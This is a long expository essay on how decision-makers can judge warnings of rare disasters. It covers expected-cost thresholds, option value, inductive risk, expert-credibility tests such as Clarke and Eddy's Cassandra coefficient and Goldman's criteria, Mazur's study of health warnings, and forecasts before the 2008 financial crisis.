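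A warning endorsed by the specialist has only a 30% chance of being true, even though the specialist recognises 80% of true warnings. Untrue warnings are so much more common that, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the specialist's mistaken endorsements outnumber the correct ones. If that rate were 2%, the probability would be 68%, the chance of failure would be about 0.7% a year, and the director should lower the water. The same calculation works for the engineer, provided that the engineer has issued enough warnings to have a record.

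### Why justified precautions look needless

An institution that follows the rule with a low threshold will usually act against harms that would not have happened. If a water authority lowers fifty reservoirs, each with a 2% chance of a dam failure that year, every decision is right because 2% is five times the threshold. Yet there is a 36% chance that none of the dams would have failed even if the water had not been lowered, and a critic could then point out that the authority lost fifty harvests without preventing a flood.

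The researcher Katja Grace makes a similar point about wolves. Grace argues that people who see serious risks from AI hesitate to say so because they fear that nothing will happen and others will accuse them of crying wolf. But if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. This follows from the threshold rule, which here gives a threshold of 1%. At that threshold, one alarm in a hundred is real and the village breaks even by responding to them all.

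Grace's figure assumes that responding to a real warning saves the whole flock. If the villagers usually arrive in time to save half of it, the limit is 49 false alarms. At least one warning in a hundred also has to be real, which was unlikely with the boy in the fable because he was lying. The hundred-to-one ratio has to hold for the people who respond, too. A shepherd who owns the sheep may be willing to raise a twentieth false alarm, but for neighbours who stand to lose only ten times the value of a night's sleep, the limit is nine. The figure also assumes that false alarms don't weaken later responses, which is disputed. Grace doesn't want to excuse alarmists for ever, and suggests scoring people's predictions over time instead of condemning every warning that comes to nothing.

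### Forecasting eruptions

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to real deaths at volcanoes. The researchers used a machine-learning model that scores the likelihood of an eruption in the next two days from four days of seismic data. They ran it on past records from five volcanoes and added up what it would have cost to close each one whenever the score passed a set level.

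Researchers estimated how much money acting on eruption forecasts would have saved at Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand where an eruption killed 22 people in December 2019. They assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, so closures pay for themselves with up to eight false alarms for every eruption caught. Between 2010 and 2020, acting on the forecasts would have cut the total cost by 36% compared with never closing the island. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, it would have saved about 90% despite 40 false alarms. If those false alarms account for the remaining 10%, each closure would have cost about 1/400 of the loss it was meant to prevent.

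The Ontake figure rests on a single eruption, and the team assumed that everyone would leave in time. The comparison also favors the volcano forecasts, because the team compared them only with never acting. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same kind of model but compares a forecast with the cheaper of two simple policies, always acting and never acting. At a site where tourism earns little, keeping visitors out permanently might cost less than either following the forecasts or never acting.

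Even a good forecast may look like a waste of money for years. Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields, had only two minor eruptions in the period studied, and by the end of it, acting on the forecasts had cost more than doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues expect this when losses are rare and large. They also note that tour operators pay for the closures while visitors are among those who benefit, so a policy can ruin somebody even if it is worthwhile overall.

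### The value of keeping options open

The threshold rule treats the decision as final, but a director who can learn more next year can also choose to wait. In 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separate work by the economist Claude Henry showed how the chance to learn more affects irreversible decisions.

The standard example is wild land that an owner can either preserve or develop. Suppose clearing a forest would yield farmland worth 60, plus 5 for an extra year's crops if the owner clears it now. The forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and scientists will know which by next year. An owner who has to decide now compares 65 for clearing with an average of 50 for keeping the forest, and clears it. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and clear it for 60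 if it is worth nothing, which averages 80. Without the new information, the best the owner could expect next year is 60, so being able to choose after learning adds 20. This gain is the option value, and it is much larger than the 5 lost by waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value can never be negative, because someone who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Choosing after learning is therefore, on average, at least as good as choosing before.

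Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. Because the director can refill a reservoir after lowering it but can't undo a flood, option value is a reason to lower the water at a somewhat smaller probability than the simple rule requires. With swine flu it favoured storing the vaccine, since an injection can't be reversed. Often both choices are partly irreversible. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and can't easily reverse the warming if they wait. There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than the ordinary difficulty of valuing a forest, and a small survey in Iowa in which it made up more than three-quarters of what people would pay for cleaner water.

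It can be worth paying to find out whether the model is right. On the director's figures, the chance of failure is slightly too low to justify lowering the water. But if the model is right, the chance is 1% a year, and lowering the water would prevent an expected $7.5 million of damage for $3 million, a net gain of $4.5 million. Boreholes that settled the question would have a three in ten chance of showing that the model is right, so they would be worth up to 0.3 × $4.5 million, or $1.35 million, for the first year alone.

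### Whether better science is a reason to wait

Officials often justify delay by saying that they will know more in a few years. Supporters of precaution sometimes cite the same prospect as a reason to act now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when each side is right.

In one economic model, a society consumes something that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on its total consumption over two periods. Before the second period, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. Better science has two opposing effects on how much the society should consume at the start. It lets people adjust later, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future more variable, since they will consume a lot after good news and very little after bad, and cautious people prepare for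 that by cutting back early.

The balance depends on people's attitudes to risk. If v is the satisfaction people get from consumption, economists measure their dislike of gambles by risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and their tendency to save against an uncertain future by prudence, P = −v‴/v″. In the simplest cases, better science justifies earlier precaution only if P is greater than 2A. For the functions economists use most, a standard measure of risk aversion must then be below 1, and published estimates of it run from 0.1 to 100. In one numerical example with the measure at 0.5, the prospect of better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people couldn't reverse the build-up. With the measure at 2 and a reversible build-up, the prospect of better information increased early consumption.

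Gollier and Treich later concluded that there is only a weak economic case for staying more flexible when uncertainty is greater. An official who wants to wait for better science therefore has to compare the harm done in the meantime with the value of what the research would show, as the National Academy of Sciences tried to do for CFCs in 1976.

### Inductive risk

The consequences of mistakes also affect how scientists handle evidence before a warning reaches anybody in charge. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that since no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free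 of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and the hypothesis that it contains no live virus doesn't specify who will receive it. This division of labour suits the threshold rule, because the engineer can supply p while the director works out C, e and L.

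But Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, to show that the two jobs are hard to keep apart. American regulators relied heavily on an experiment that Dow Chemical published in 1978, in which scientists fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists later re-examined the slides of rat livers twice and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the second review, in 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote. Calling every doubtful slide harmless makes dioxin look safer and may lead regulators to do too little, while calling them all cancerous may lead regulators to do too much. Pathologists make these judgements before anyone calculates a probability, and the official who receives the figure can't see them.

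Hidden judgements can lead an institution to count the same worry twice. If the seepage specialist rounds every doubtful reading towards danger, and the director then applies a threshold that already allows for the severity of a flood, the director will lower the reservoir too readily. A specialist who rounds the other way to avoid looking foolish causes the opposite error.

### When the data fit a range of probabilities

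Sometimes the evidence doesn't support a single figure for the probability of harm. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) criticises analysts who pick one anyway, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". He would have them state the whole range that the data and believable assumptions allow, then choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

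Suppose the director can say only that the chance of failure this year is between 0.1% and 2%. If it is 0.1%, lowering the water costs $3 million and prevents an expected $0.75 million of damage, so the regret from acting is $2.25 million. If it is 2%, lowering the water prevents an expected $15 million of damage at the same cost, so the regret from not acting is $12 million. Acting therefore has the smaller maximum regret. Manski's method can also lead to a partial measure. If the director can lower the water part of the way, and the cost and protection shrink in proportion, the best choice is about 84% of the full amount, because the regret is then the same at both ends of the range.

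This avoids inventing a probability, but the answer depends heavily on the ends of the range. In a simple choice between acting and not acting, the rule amounts to using the midpoint. If the upper end were 0.5% instead of 2%, the midpoint would fall below the threshold and the reservoir would stay full. People who disagreed about the probability will therefore disagree about the range. The list of possibilities may also be incomplete. Chemists' ozone models, for example, once left out reactions on cloud particles. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving doubtful possibilities partial weight and limiting how bad an unlisted one could be, though somebody still has to choose the weights and limits.

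### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The probability needed to justify acting falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss can justify acting on almost any probability. Jeffrey found this pattern in Socrates' defence of inquiry. If knowledge is worth about a thousand times the effort of seeking it, looking for it is rational even with a one in a thousand chance of success. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies religious faith, works the same way. If warnings were judged this way, whoever described the worst catastrophe could control the whole budget. Nobody can show that the chance of a given disaster is below one in a trillion, and someone whose warning seems too improbable can always claim that there would be more victims.

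One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This is practical, but the result depends on the period over which people count the danger. A director who ignores anything below one in a thousand would pay attention to a 0.3% chance of failure this year but dismiss the same danger if it were counted week by week.

A better answer is to examine the figures more closely. Past forecasts can't be used to tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance, so a figure that small mostly reflects the assumptions behind it. A warner who describes a vast loss must also explain why the proposed measure would avert a meaningful share of it, e, and why the measure isn't just as likely to cause some other disaster. These checks don't remove the problem entirely, since a warning could in principle pass them all and still rest on a minute probability. But many serious warnings don't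 depend on such small chances. The chances the swine flu committee had in mind were far larger, and the dam's 0.3% a year is similar to risks that people insure against.

### Many hazards and one budget

An authority with thirty suspect dams may find that half pass the threshold and that it can't afford to act on all of those. The threshold for a single hazard is then too low, because money spent on one dam is no longer available for another. The authority should rank its options by the expected loss each averts per dollar, peL/C, and fund them in that order until the money runs out. If the last option it can afford averts $2 of expected damage per dollar, every other option must avert at least that much to be funded, and the threshold for lowering our director's reservoir doubles to 0.8%.

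Ranking tends to favour cheap measures. A set of gauges that costs $200,000 and averts an expected $1 million of damage ranks above lowering a reservoir for $3 million to avert $4.5 million, even though the second prevents more damage. Ranking also answers the objection that acting on one engineer's model would oblige the authority to act on every engineer's. But it requires comparable estimates for all thirty dams, and an engineer who exaggerates the danger at one takes money from the rest.

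### Where the probabilities come from

The most serious objection is that people often make up the probabilities. Economists can estimate the chance of a financial crisis from credit data, and seismologists have years of recordings from a volcano. For a hazard that nobody has seen before, an estimate of 3% may be only a guess, though it can look like a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet. An official who wants a particular result can usually reach it by adjusting p or L. Even official values for a life vary widely. Ardid and colleagues cite $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States.

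Defenders reply that officials who refuse to estimate the probability still make decisions that imply one. A director who leaves the reservoir full behaves as if the chance of failure were below 0.4%, and saying so gives other people something to dispute. The director can calculate this threshold without estimating the chance of failure, then ask specialists only whether that chance is clearly above or below it. If it is too close to the threshold to tell, a mistake costs little on average. For example, lowering the water when the true probability is 0.3% wastes an expected $0.75 million, which is small compared with the losses from a possible flood.

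This reply works best when specialists can agree on a rough range. With an illegible warning, the director can't judge the range either, and Bayes' rule helps only if someone can say which past warnings are comparable. The engineer's warning might belong with those about old dams, those from untested computer models or those from junior staff, and each group could have a different base rate. For a hazard without precedent, there may be no comparable group, and the director then has little to go on except what is known about the people who supplied the number.

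## The case for judging the warner

People who favour judging the warner think that officials who can't assess an argument should look at who is making it, how that person reached it and how critics answer it. For example, a director who can't follow forty pages of equations can still find out who wrote them, whether that engineer has predicted seepage correctly at other dams, and whether the owner's reply addressed the boreholes or only criticised the engineer's manners. Most people already choose doctors and mechanics in roughly this way. The method works for warnings only if outsiders can see differences between the people who turn out to be right and those who turn out to be wrong.

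### Clarke and Eddy's scheme

Richard Clarke, the White House official who told the 9/11 Commission how many threat warnings there had been, later tried to work out how to identify the good ones. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R.P. Eddy, who runs a private intelligence firm, describe experts who foresaw disasters but could not get others to act. They call these experts Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but was cursed never to be believed. Their "Cassandra coefficient" has 24 factors under four headings: the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. Users score each heading high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times (2017). In a review also called *Warnings*, Garber (2017) stresses that the scheme is a guide to judgement, not a formula.

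Clarke considers the warner the most important of the four. He told the video site Big Think that Cassandras are recognised experts who typically have never predicted a disaster before and usually run the programme that collects the data. They question what their colleagues believe and feel personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many are anxious, and some are hard to like, partly because they become more strident when nobody listens.

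Decision-makers often lack the training to follow the evidence, or took the job with other plans and don't want to drop them. Some dislike the remedy on political grounds. Responsibility may also be so widely shared that nobody has to act. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke gives the example of the credit-reporting firm Equifax. A data scientist there repeatedly warned that hackers could get in, but several people shared responsibility for responding.

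The main obstacle under the third heading, the issue, is what Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of dismissing a prediction because nothing like it has happened before. Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, warned that a new terrorist organisation would seize territory larger than many countries, including cities of over a million people. Clarke told Big Think that officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating because no terrorist group had ever done this. ISIS later did what Ford had predicted. Hazards that sound ridiculous have a similar problem. People giggled when Clarke and Eddy asked them about an asteroid destroying a city.

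The main question about critics of a warning is whether they find fault with the data and analysis or simply reject the warning. Who pays them also matters, since tobacco companies once hired experts to say that smoking was harmless.

Clarke and Eddy want the US government to do this work routinely. Clarke's *Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Penn Gazette, describes a National Warning Office attached to the White House. The office would look for possible disasters that no department is dealing with, and leave ongoing problems such as obesity to others. It would find the people who see a risk first and test what they say, with help from a small group of staff drawn from every cabinet department. It would also try to make it safer for qualified experts to dissent. Clarke and Eddy's proposed responses range from closer surveillance to prevention. Garber complains that they don't explain how to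 rank such threats against those that already occupy officials, such as threats from Russia or North Korea.

### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

One of the book's cases is Bernard Madoff's investment fund, a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went six times to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, with formulas and charts.

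Markopolos scores highly as a warner. He was a persistent expert with data, and Eddy told the podcaster Altucher in *Secrets in Life* that the SEC found him obnoxious. The decision-makers also fit the pattern, because Markopolos was explaining mathematics to lawyers. The issue doesn't, since Ponzi schemes are an old kind of fraud and stopping one requires no great upheaval. *Book review*, by the professional investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor, scores the case high for the warner, moderate for the decision-makers and low for both the issue and the critics. The reviewer would therefore have given the warnings about Madoff a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might score the case differently, and if careful readers can disagree this much, officials under pressure could too.

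The low score for the issue is odd, because a familiar kind of fraud is easier to believe in than an unprecedented one, and familiarity ought to count in a warning's favour. The score is low because the scheme mixes the question of whether a warning is right with the question of whether officials are likely to ignore it even if it is. Clarke says that the scheme can begin to separate the Cassandras from the alarmists, but most of the factors under "decision-maker" and "issue" concern only whether officials are likely to ignore a warning. An unprecedented hazard, a busy official and a politically awkward remedy are obstacles to false warnings too. They are good reasons for a director to distrust a first impulse to dismiss the engineer, but they aren't evidence that the dam is weak.

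Even a lawyer who couldn't follow a single formula could have checked on Madoff simply by asking how large the options market was. According to Eddy, Madoff claimed to trade $60 billion worth of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and there weren't that many on the market.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a lay person can reasonably prefer one expert to another without becoming an expert. He calls a statement esoteric if only specialists are in a position to check it, and exoteric if outsiders can. The size of the options market was close to exoteric, while most of what Markopolos told the SEC was not. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence:

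1. How well each expert answers the other's arguments.
2. How many other experts agree.
3. What other experts think of each one's competence, including formal qualifications.
4. What interests or biases each expert has.
5. How often each has been right before.

Watching experts debate can help people judge a warner even when they can't follow the arguments. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam is unsafe and the owner's consultant disagrees. If the engineer has a reply to every point the consultant makes, and the consultant has no reply to the engineer's, the engineer probably knows more about the dam. But a smooth manner proves little, because people can buy coaching.

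Numbers count for less than they seem to. In the earlier calculation, a specialist's endorsement raised the probability that the engineer's warning was true from 5% to about 30%, which means that it multiplied the odds by 8. Suppose a second specialist, who is just as reliable, now agrees. Goldman shows that the odds change by a further factor, which is

P(second agrees | first agrees, warning true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, warning untrue).

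If the second specialist works from separate boreholes, and so makes separate mistakes, the factor is again 8 and the probability rises to 77%. The dam's chance of failing is then nearly 0.8% a year, and lowering the water is clearly worth it. If the second specialist repeats the first one's opinion, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. It also stays at 30% if the second specialist agrees only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not the warning is true. Ten experts who trained under the same professor may therefore add little to the professor's own opinion.

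Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, for example when all its members gain funding by overstating their findings. Warners can have this bias as easily as the people who dismiss them.

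Goldman thinks a person's past record may be the best evidence of their expertise, because anyone can sometimes check later what only experts can check now. Few people today can check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have relevant knowledge, even if onlookers don't know what it is.

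Clarke and Eddy would agree with Goldman about interests and about listening to how critics reply, but on two other points they almost reverse his advice. Their ideal warner disagrees with most other experts, whereas Goldman counts agreement in an expert's favour if it is independent. And a warner who has never predicted a disaster before has no record of warnings to check. (The engineer may still have a record of smaller predictions, such as gauge readings, if anybody has kept score.)

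### Asking critics to find the mistake

Clarke says that Cassandras repeatedly ask other experts to prove them wrong, and that nobody can. A willingness to be tested is a good sign, but other experts' failure to disprove a claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kehoe made much the same offer when defending leaded petrol in 1925, and nobody could prove him wrong at the time.

The book's example is James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist who thinks the sea will rise much faster than the United Nations climate panel predicts. Other experts told Clarke and Eddy that Hansen was making leaps of faith, but none said his data were wrong. Hansen replied that to satisfy them he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly, and that by the time the evidence met their standards it would be too late. This is a reasonable complaint, as it was with ozone in 1980.

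But sound data can lead to a wrong conclusion. Hansen points to a period more than 100,000 years ago that was only about 1°C warmer than today, when the sea stood 5 to 9 metres higher. A critic can accept all of that and still doubt that so much ice could melt within fifty years. Clarke went further than Hansen, saying at MIT soon after the book came out that the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even the smaller rise by the later date would take an average of more than 10 centimetres a year, and the sea is now rising by less than 1 centimetre a year. Hansen's excellent qualifications don't make this forecast likely.

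### Mazur's 31 warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 health warnings first raised between 1948 and 1971, on subjects such as fluoridation, nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. He took them from Edward Lawless's case studies of public controversies over technology, published in 1977. With about thirty more years of evidence, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings had been valid and 13 had not. He then looked for differences between the two groups that a newspaper reader could have noticed when the warnings were first raised.

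The source of a warning made the most difference to whether it proved true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or campaign groups, so fewer than half of the officials' and campaigners' warnings were true. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that a warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared in isolation than if other health scares were already in the news. This may be because people who have just heard about one poison are more willing to believe in another.

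Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be valid as those that got routine treatment, and neither the amount nor the style of news coverage made a difference. An official who acts on the most publicised warnings, or who dismisses a warning because campaigners have exaggerated it, is therefore choosing more or less at random.

This is better evidence than a set of famous disasters, because Lawless collected the cases before anybody could know how they would all turn out. But there are only 31 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists raised 15 of the warnings and were right about 12, while other sources were right about 6 of 16. If the source made no difference, a gap at least that large in the scientists' favour would still occur by chance about 2% of the time. If one verdict in each group were different, making the scores 11 and 7,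 that figure would rise to almost 10%.

Verdicts on warnings do change, and Hansen and Tickner, who drew on Mazur's book, found the evidence still inconclusive for about a third of the alleged false alarms they reviewed. Mazur acknowledged that opponents of a technology predictably see more risk in it than its supporters do, and that feuding experts have plenty of room to disagree. The later consensus he relied on comes largely from recognised scientific institutions, which could have biased his verdicts slightly in favour of warnings that began there.

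The figure of 18 out of 31 also can't be used as the base rate for warnings in general. Lawless collected public controversies, so an editor had already chosen to publish every warning on the list. Warnings in memos that nobody read are missing, whether they were right or wrong. Mazur's categories can be hard to apply. For example, the swine flu warning of 1976 came from the CDC, which is both a government agency and a leading scientific institution.

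Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned in 1962 about the insecticide DDT, fails on both of Mazur's marks. She had some scientific training but no research post, and Mazur describes her as writing as a journalist and a citizen. Her warning wasn't isolated either, because readers remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. An official who used Mazur's marks as a filter would have dismissed her warning, yet the harm to wildlife was real, and the case was arguably the most important in the rise of the modern environmental movement.

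### Warners chosen after the event

Clarke and Eddy started from people who had accurately predicted a disaster, rather than from a list like Lawless's. They wrote up seven of these people and asked what they had in common. This method can show how common a trait is among people who were right, but not among people who were wrong, and a director needs both figures. Suppose one warning in twenty is true, and everyone who gives a true warning is an expert with data and a strong sense of duty. If half of those who give false warnings also fit that description, finding that the engineer fits it raises the probability that the warning is true from 5% to only 9.5%.

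The figure of half may be too low. One of the book's Cassandras foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. But the reviewer at Bayesian Investor, who chooses companies for a living, says that thousands of equally competent people are always warning about some company, and that their good warnings look much like their bad ones. Similarly, a reader of Clarke's article in The Penn Gazette noted that somebody who forecast an extreme downturn in every major city would be right about a few. Clarke guards against this by excluding people who predict disasters all the time, but that still leaves people who each make a single prediction, a few of whom will be right by luck.

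The same reviewer tried the scheme on other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, the shortage of internet addresses, and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. The answer was "maybe" in every case.

The book does begin a fairer comparison. Several people warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too low, and somebody at one nuclear site listened. The reviewer found no difference between the warner who succeeded and those who failed, except that the successful one seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. That might help a warner get a hearing, but it would not help an official decide whom to believe.

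Being right about a hazard also doesn't make someone right about the remedy. Ford wanted the United States to train and equip the Syrian opposition, and Clarke and Eddy think this would have stopped ISIS from taking over the opposition. The Washington Times' reviewer doubts that, because the rebels were a more mixed group than Clarke and Eddy's book suggests. Ford's foresight was evidence of how likely the harm was, but much weaker evidence of how much of it his plan would have prevented.

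### Insiders and outsiders

Clarke told his MIT audience that a warning can't come from "any old person off the street". This rule keeps out most cranks, but it also keeps out people the experts have never heard of, so the method finds experts who disagree with their colleagues. A twenty-six-year-old engineer with one model would probably not qualify. Garber notes that most of the book's current warners have links to prestigious institutions. Clarke and Eddy do make exceptions, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the subject of their chapter on AI, who is self-taught and has no degree.

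A warner's standing also depends on the field in question. In 1965, Patterson was a distinguished geochemist, but the argument about lead was medical, and Kehoe was the leading medical authority on it. An official who ranked the two men by their reputation in medicine would have believed Kehoe.

Some philosophers doubt that judging experts helps much. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely than novices to be right and have much the same biases. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that lay people have little chance of settling a technical dispute, but argues that they should also give up trying to decide which expert to trust.

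Mizrahi's claim and Mazur's results seem to conflict, probably because they measure different things. Mizrahi is writing about experts' judgements, while Mazur's more reliable warnings came from normal scientific research, in which somebody had taken measurements by a method that colleagues would recognise. If the method makes these warnings more reliable, an official should give less weight to the warner's rank and more to how the warner reached the conclusion. This would be fairer to outsiders such as the young engineer, who can't quickly acquire a reputation but can publish the borehole data and let a stranger rerun the model. Patterson would have done well on such a test because he was careful about contamination, but the official would have needed advice from someone who knew how easily lead gets into a sample.

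## Whether sound warnings could be picked out before the 2008 financial crisis

The five views disagree first about whether anyone can recognise a sound warning before the harm arrives. Judging the warner depends on being able to do so, and comparing chances with costs requires at least a rough probability. People who prefer to wait for evidence mostly doubt that anyone can. The 2008 financial crisis is a good test because economists had published forecasts for years beforehand, and anyone can still check what they said and when.

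The crisis grew out of American mortgages. House prices began to fall in 2006, borrowers defaulted, and banks couldn't tell which of them held the losses. In August 2007 they became reluctant to lend to one another. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, lending between banks nearly stopped, and a deep recession followed.

### Rajan's argument at Jackson Hole

On 27 August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to discuss the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked in his talk whether modern finance had made the world riskier.

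Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, started from how people in finance are paid. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers were cautious because they mostly earned a fixed salary and knew that depositors might withdraw their money if the bank took foolish risks. By 2005, much of people's savings had moved to mutual funds, hedge funds and similar firms, whose managers earned more if they beat their rivals. Good returns attracted more money than bad returns drove away, so managers gained more from success than they lost from failure.

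Rajan thought this would tempt managers to take risks that investors couldn't see. The easiest risk to hide is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a fund guarantees other people's loans for a yearly fee of 2%, and each year it has a one in forty chance of having to pay out the full amount. On average, the fund loses half a per cent a year. But it has an 88% chance of going five years without a payout, and during that time the manager seems to be earning an extra 2% a year for no extra risk.

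Managers also had a reason to copy each other, since someone who fails along with everybody else can blame the market and find another job. In a boom, many of them could end up with the same hidden risk. Banks might not be able to rescue these managers, because they sold many of the loans they made but usually kept the part that would take the first losses, and they relied on markets that might freeze in a crisis. Rajan concluded that these changes may have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

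His remedies were modest. He suggested that supervisors look beyond banks to firms such as hedge funds, and that top managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

In a prepared reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that new financial products spread risk more widely, so individual investors could take more of it without endangering the whole system. He noted that lenders had kept lending between 2001 and 2003, even as share prices fell steeply and more borrowers defaulted. If managers were copying each other more, he would have expected prices in financial markets to become more volatile, but they hadn't clearly done so over 25 years. He also thought that fund companies would restrain their managers to protect their reputations, and that firms would easily get round any rules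 on pay. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, more bluntly called the premise of Rajan's paper slightly Luddite. He compared modern finance to modern transport, which can produce bigger accidents but leaves travellers far better off.

Kohn addressed Rajan's argument rather than attacking him, so by Clarke and Eddy's criteria he was a critic to take seriously. But Rajan had already answered Kohn's main point. If managers were hiding tail risks, markets would look calm until the disaster, so years of calm weren't evidence for either view. Rajan had also doubted that the shocks so far had been large enough, or in the right places, to test the system, and Kohn's best example was one of those shocks.

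But anyone who predicts a hidden disaster can explain away calm markets in the same way. Rajan gave no date, and he admitted that nobody would know whether his worries were serious "until the system has been tested". A sensible listener in 2005 could hardly have concluded that he was right.

The same listener could have concluded that Rajan's premises were worth checking. Rajan remarked that people were asking bankers whether they knew where their risks were held. Supervisors could have put that question to every large bank and fund and insisted on an answer. This would have cost very little compared with a crisis, and they would not have had to settle Rajan's argument with Kohn first.

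### Bezemer's twelve forecasters

After the crisis, many officials said that nobody had foreseen it. Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in December 2008 that he didn't know anyone who had predicted the course of events. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, went looking for people who had. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, knew that his search would also turn up lucky guesses, since even a stopped clock is right twice a day. He therefore included people only if they:

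- explained how they had reached their conclusion;
- predicted a recession as well as a fall in house prices, and explained how one would lead to the other;
- had made the prediction themselves, in public;
- gave some idea of when it would happen.

Twelve people met all four conditions. They included a stockbroker, a newsletter writer, a graduate student in Copenhagen and two well-known American professors, Nouriel Roubini and Robert Shiller. Rajan didn't qualify, because he hadn't said when the trouble would come.

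Some of the twelve predicted the timing accurately. In 2005, the British commentator Fred Harrison wrote that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008, and British house prices began to fall in November 2007. Others were broadly right but wrong or vague about the timing. Dean Baker, a Washington economist, expected the American economy to shrink by 0.7% in 2007, but it grew by about 2%, and the recession started that December. Kurt Richebächer, the newsletter writer, announced in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", which was too vague to be much help in deciding when to act.

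At least one of the forecasts looks worse now than it did in 2009. Stephen Keen, an Australian economist, wrote in December 2006 that Australia was heading for a recession and might already be in one. Bezemer supported this with official forecasts from early 2009 that the Australian economy would shrink that year. But Australia got through the crisis without two successive quarters of falling output, the usual definition of a recession.

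Bezemer's main claim is that the twelve had a way of thinking in common. They looked at the economy as an accountant would, by following money and debt from one group to another. In such a model, every payment comes from somewhere and goes somewhere, so the surpluses and deficits of all the groups must add up to zero:

private balance + government balance + foreign balance = 0.

In 2000, Wynne Godley and Randall Wray argued that American growth depended on rising private debt and would falter when the borrowing slowed. If, for example, the American government takes in 2% of GDP (the country's yearly output) more than it spends, and foreigners earn 4% of GDP more from Americans than they pay them, then American households and firms must be spending 6% of GDP more than their income. They have to borrow or run down their savings to do this, and they can't do so forever.

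Most official forecasters used models that left debt out. One leading American model had about 600 variables, but none for debt or flows of credit. In September 2007 the chairman of the firm that ran it still put the chance of a recession below 50%. In May that year, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had called the economic situation "in many ways better than what we have experienced in years".

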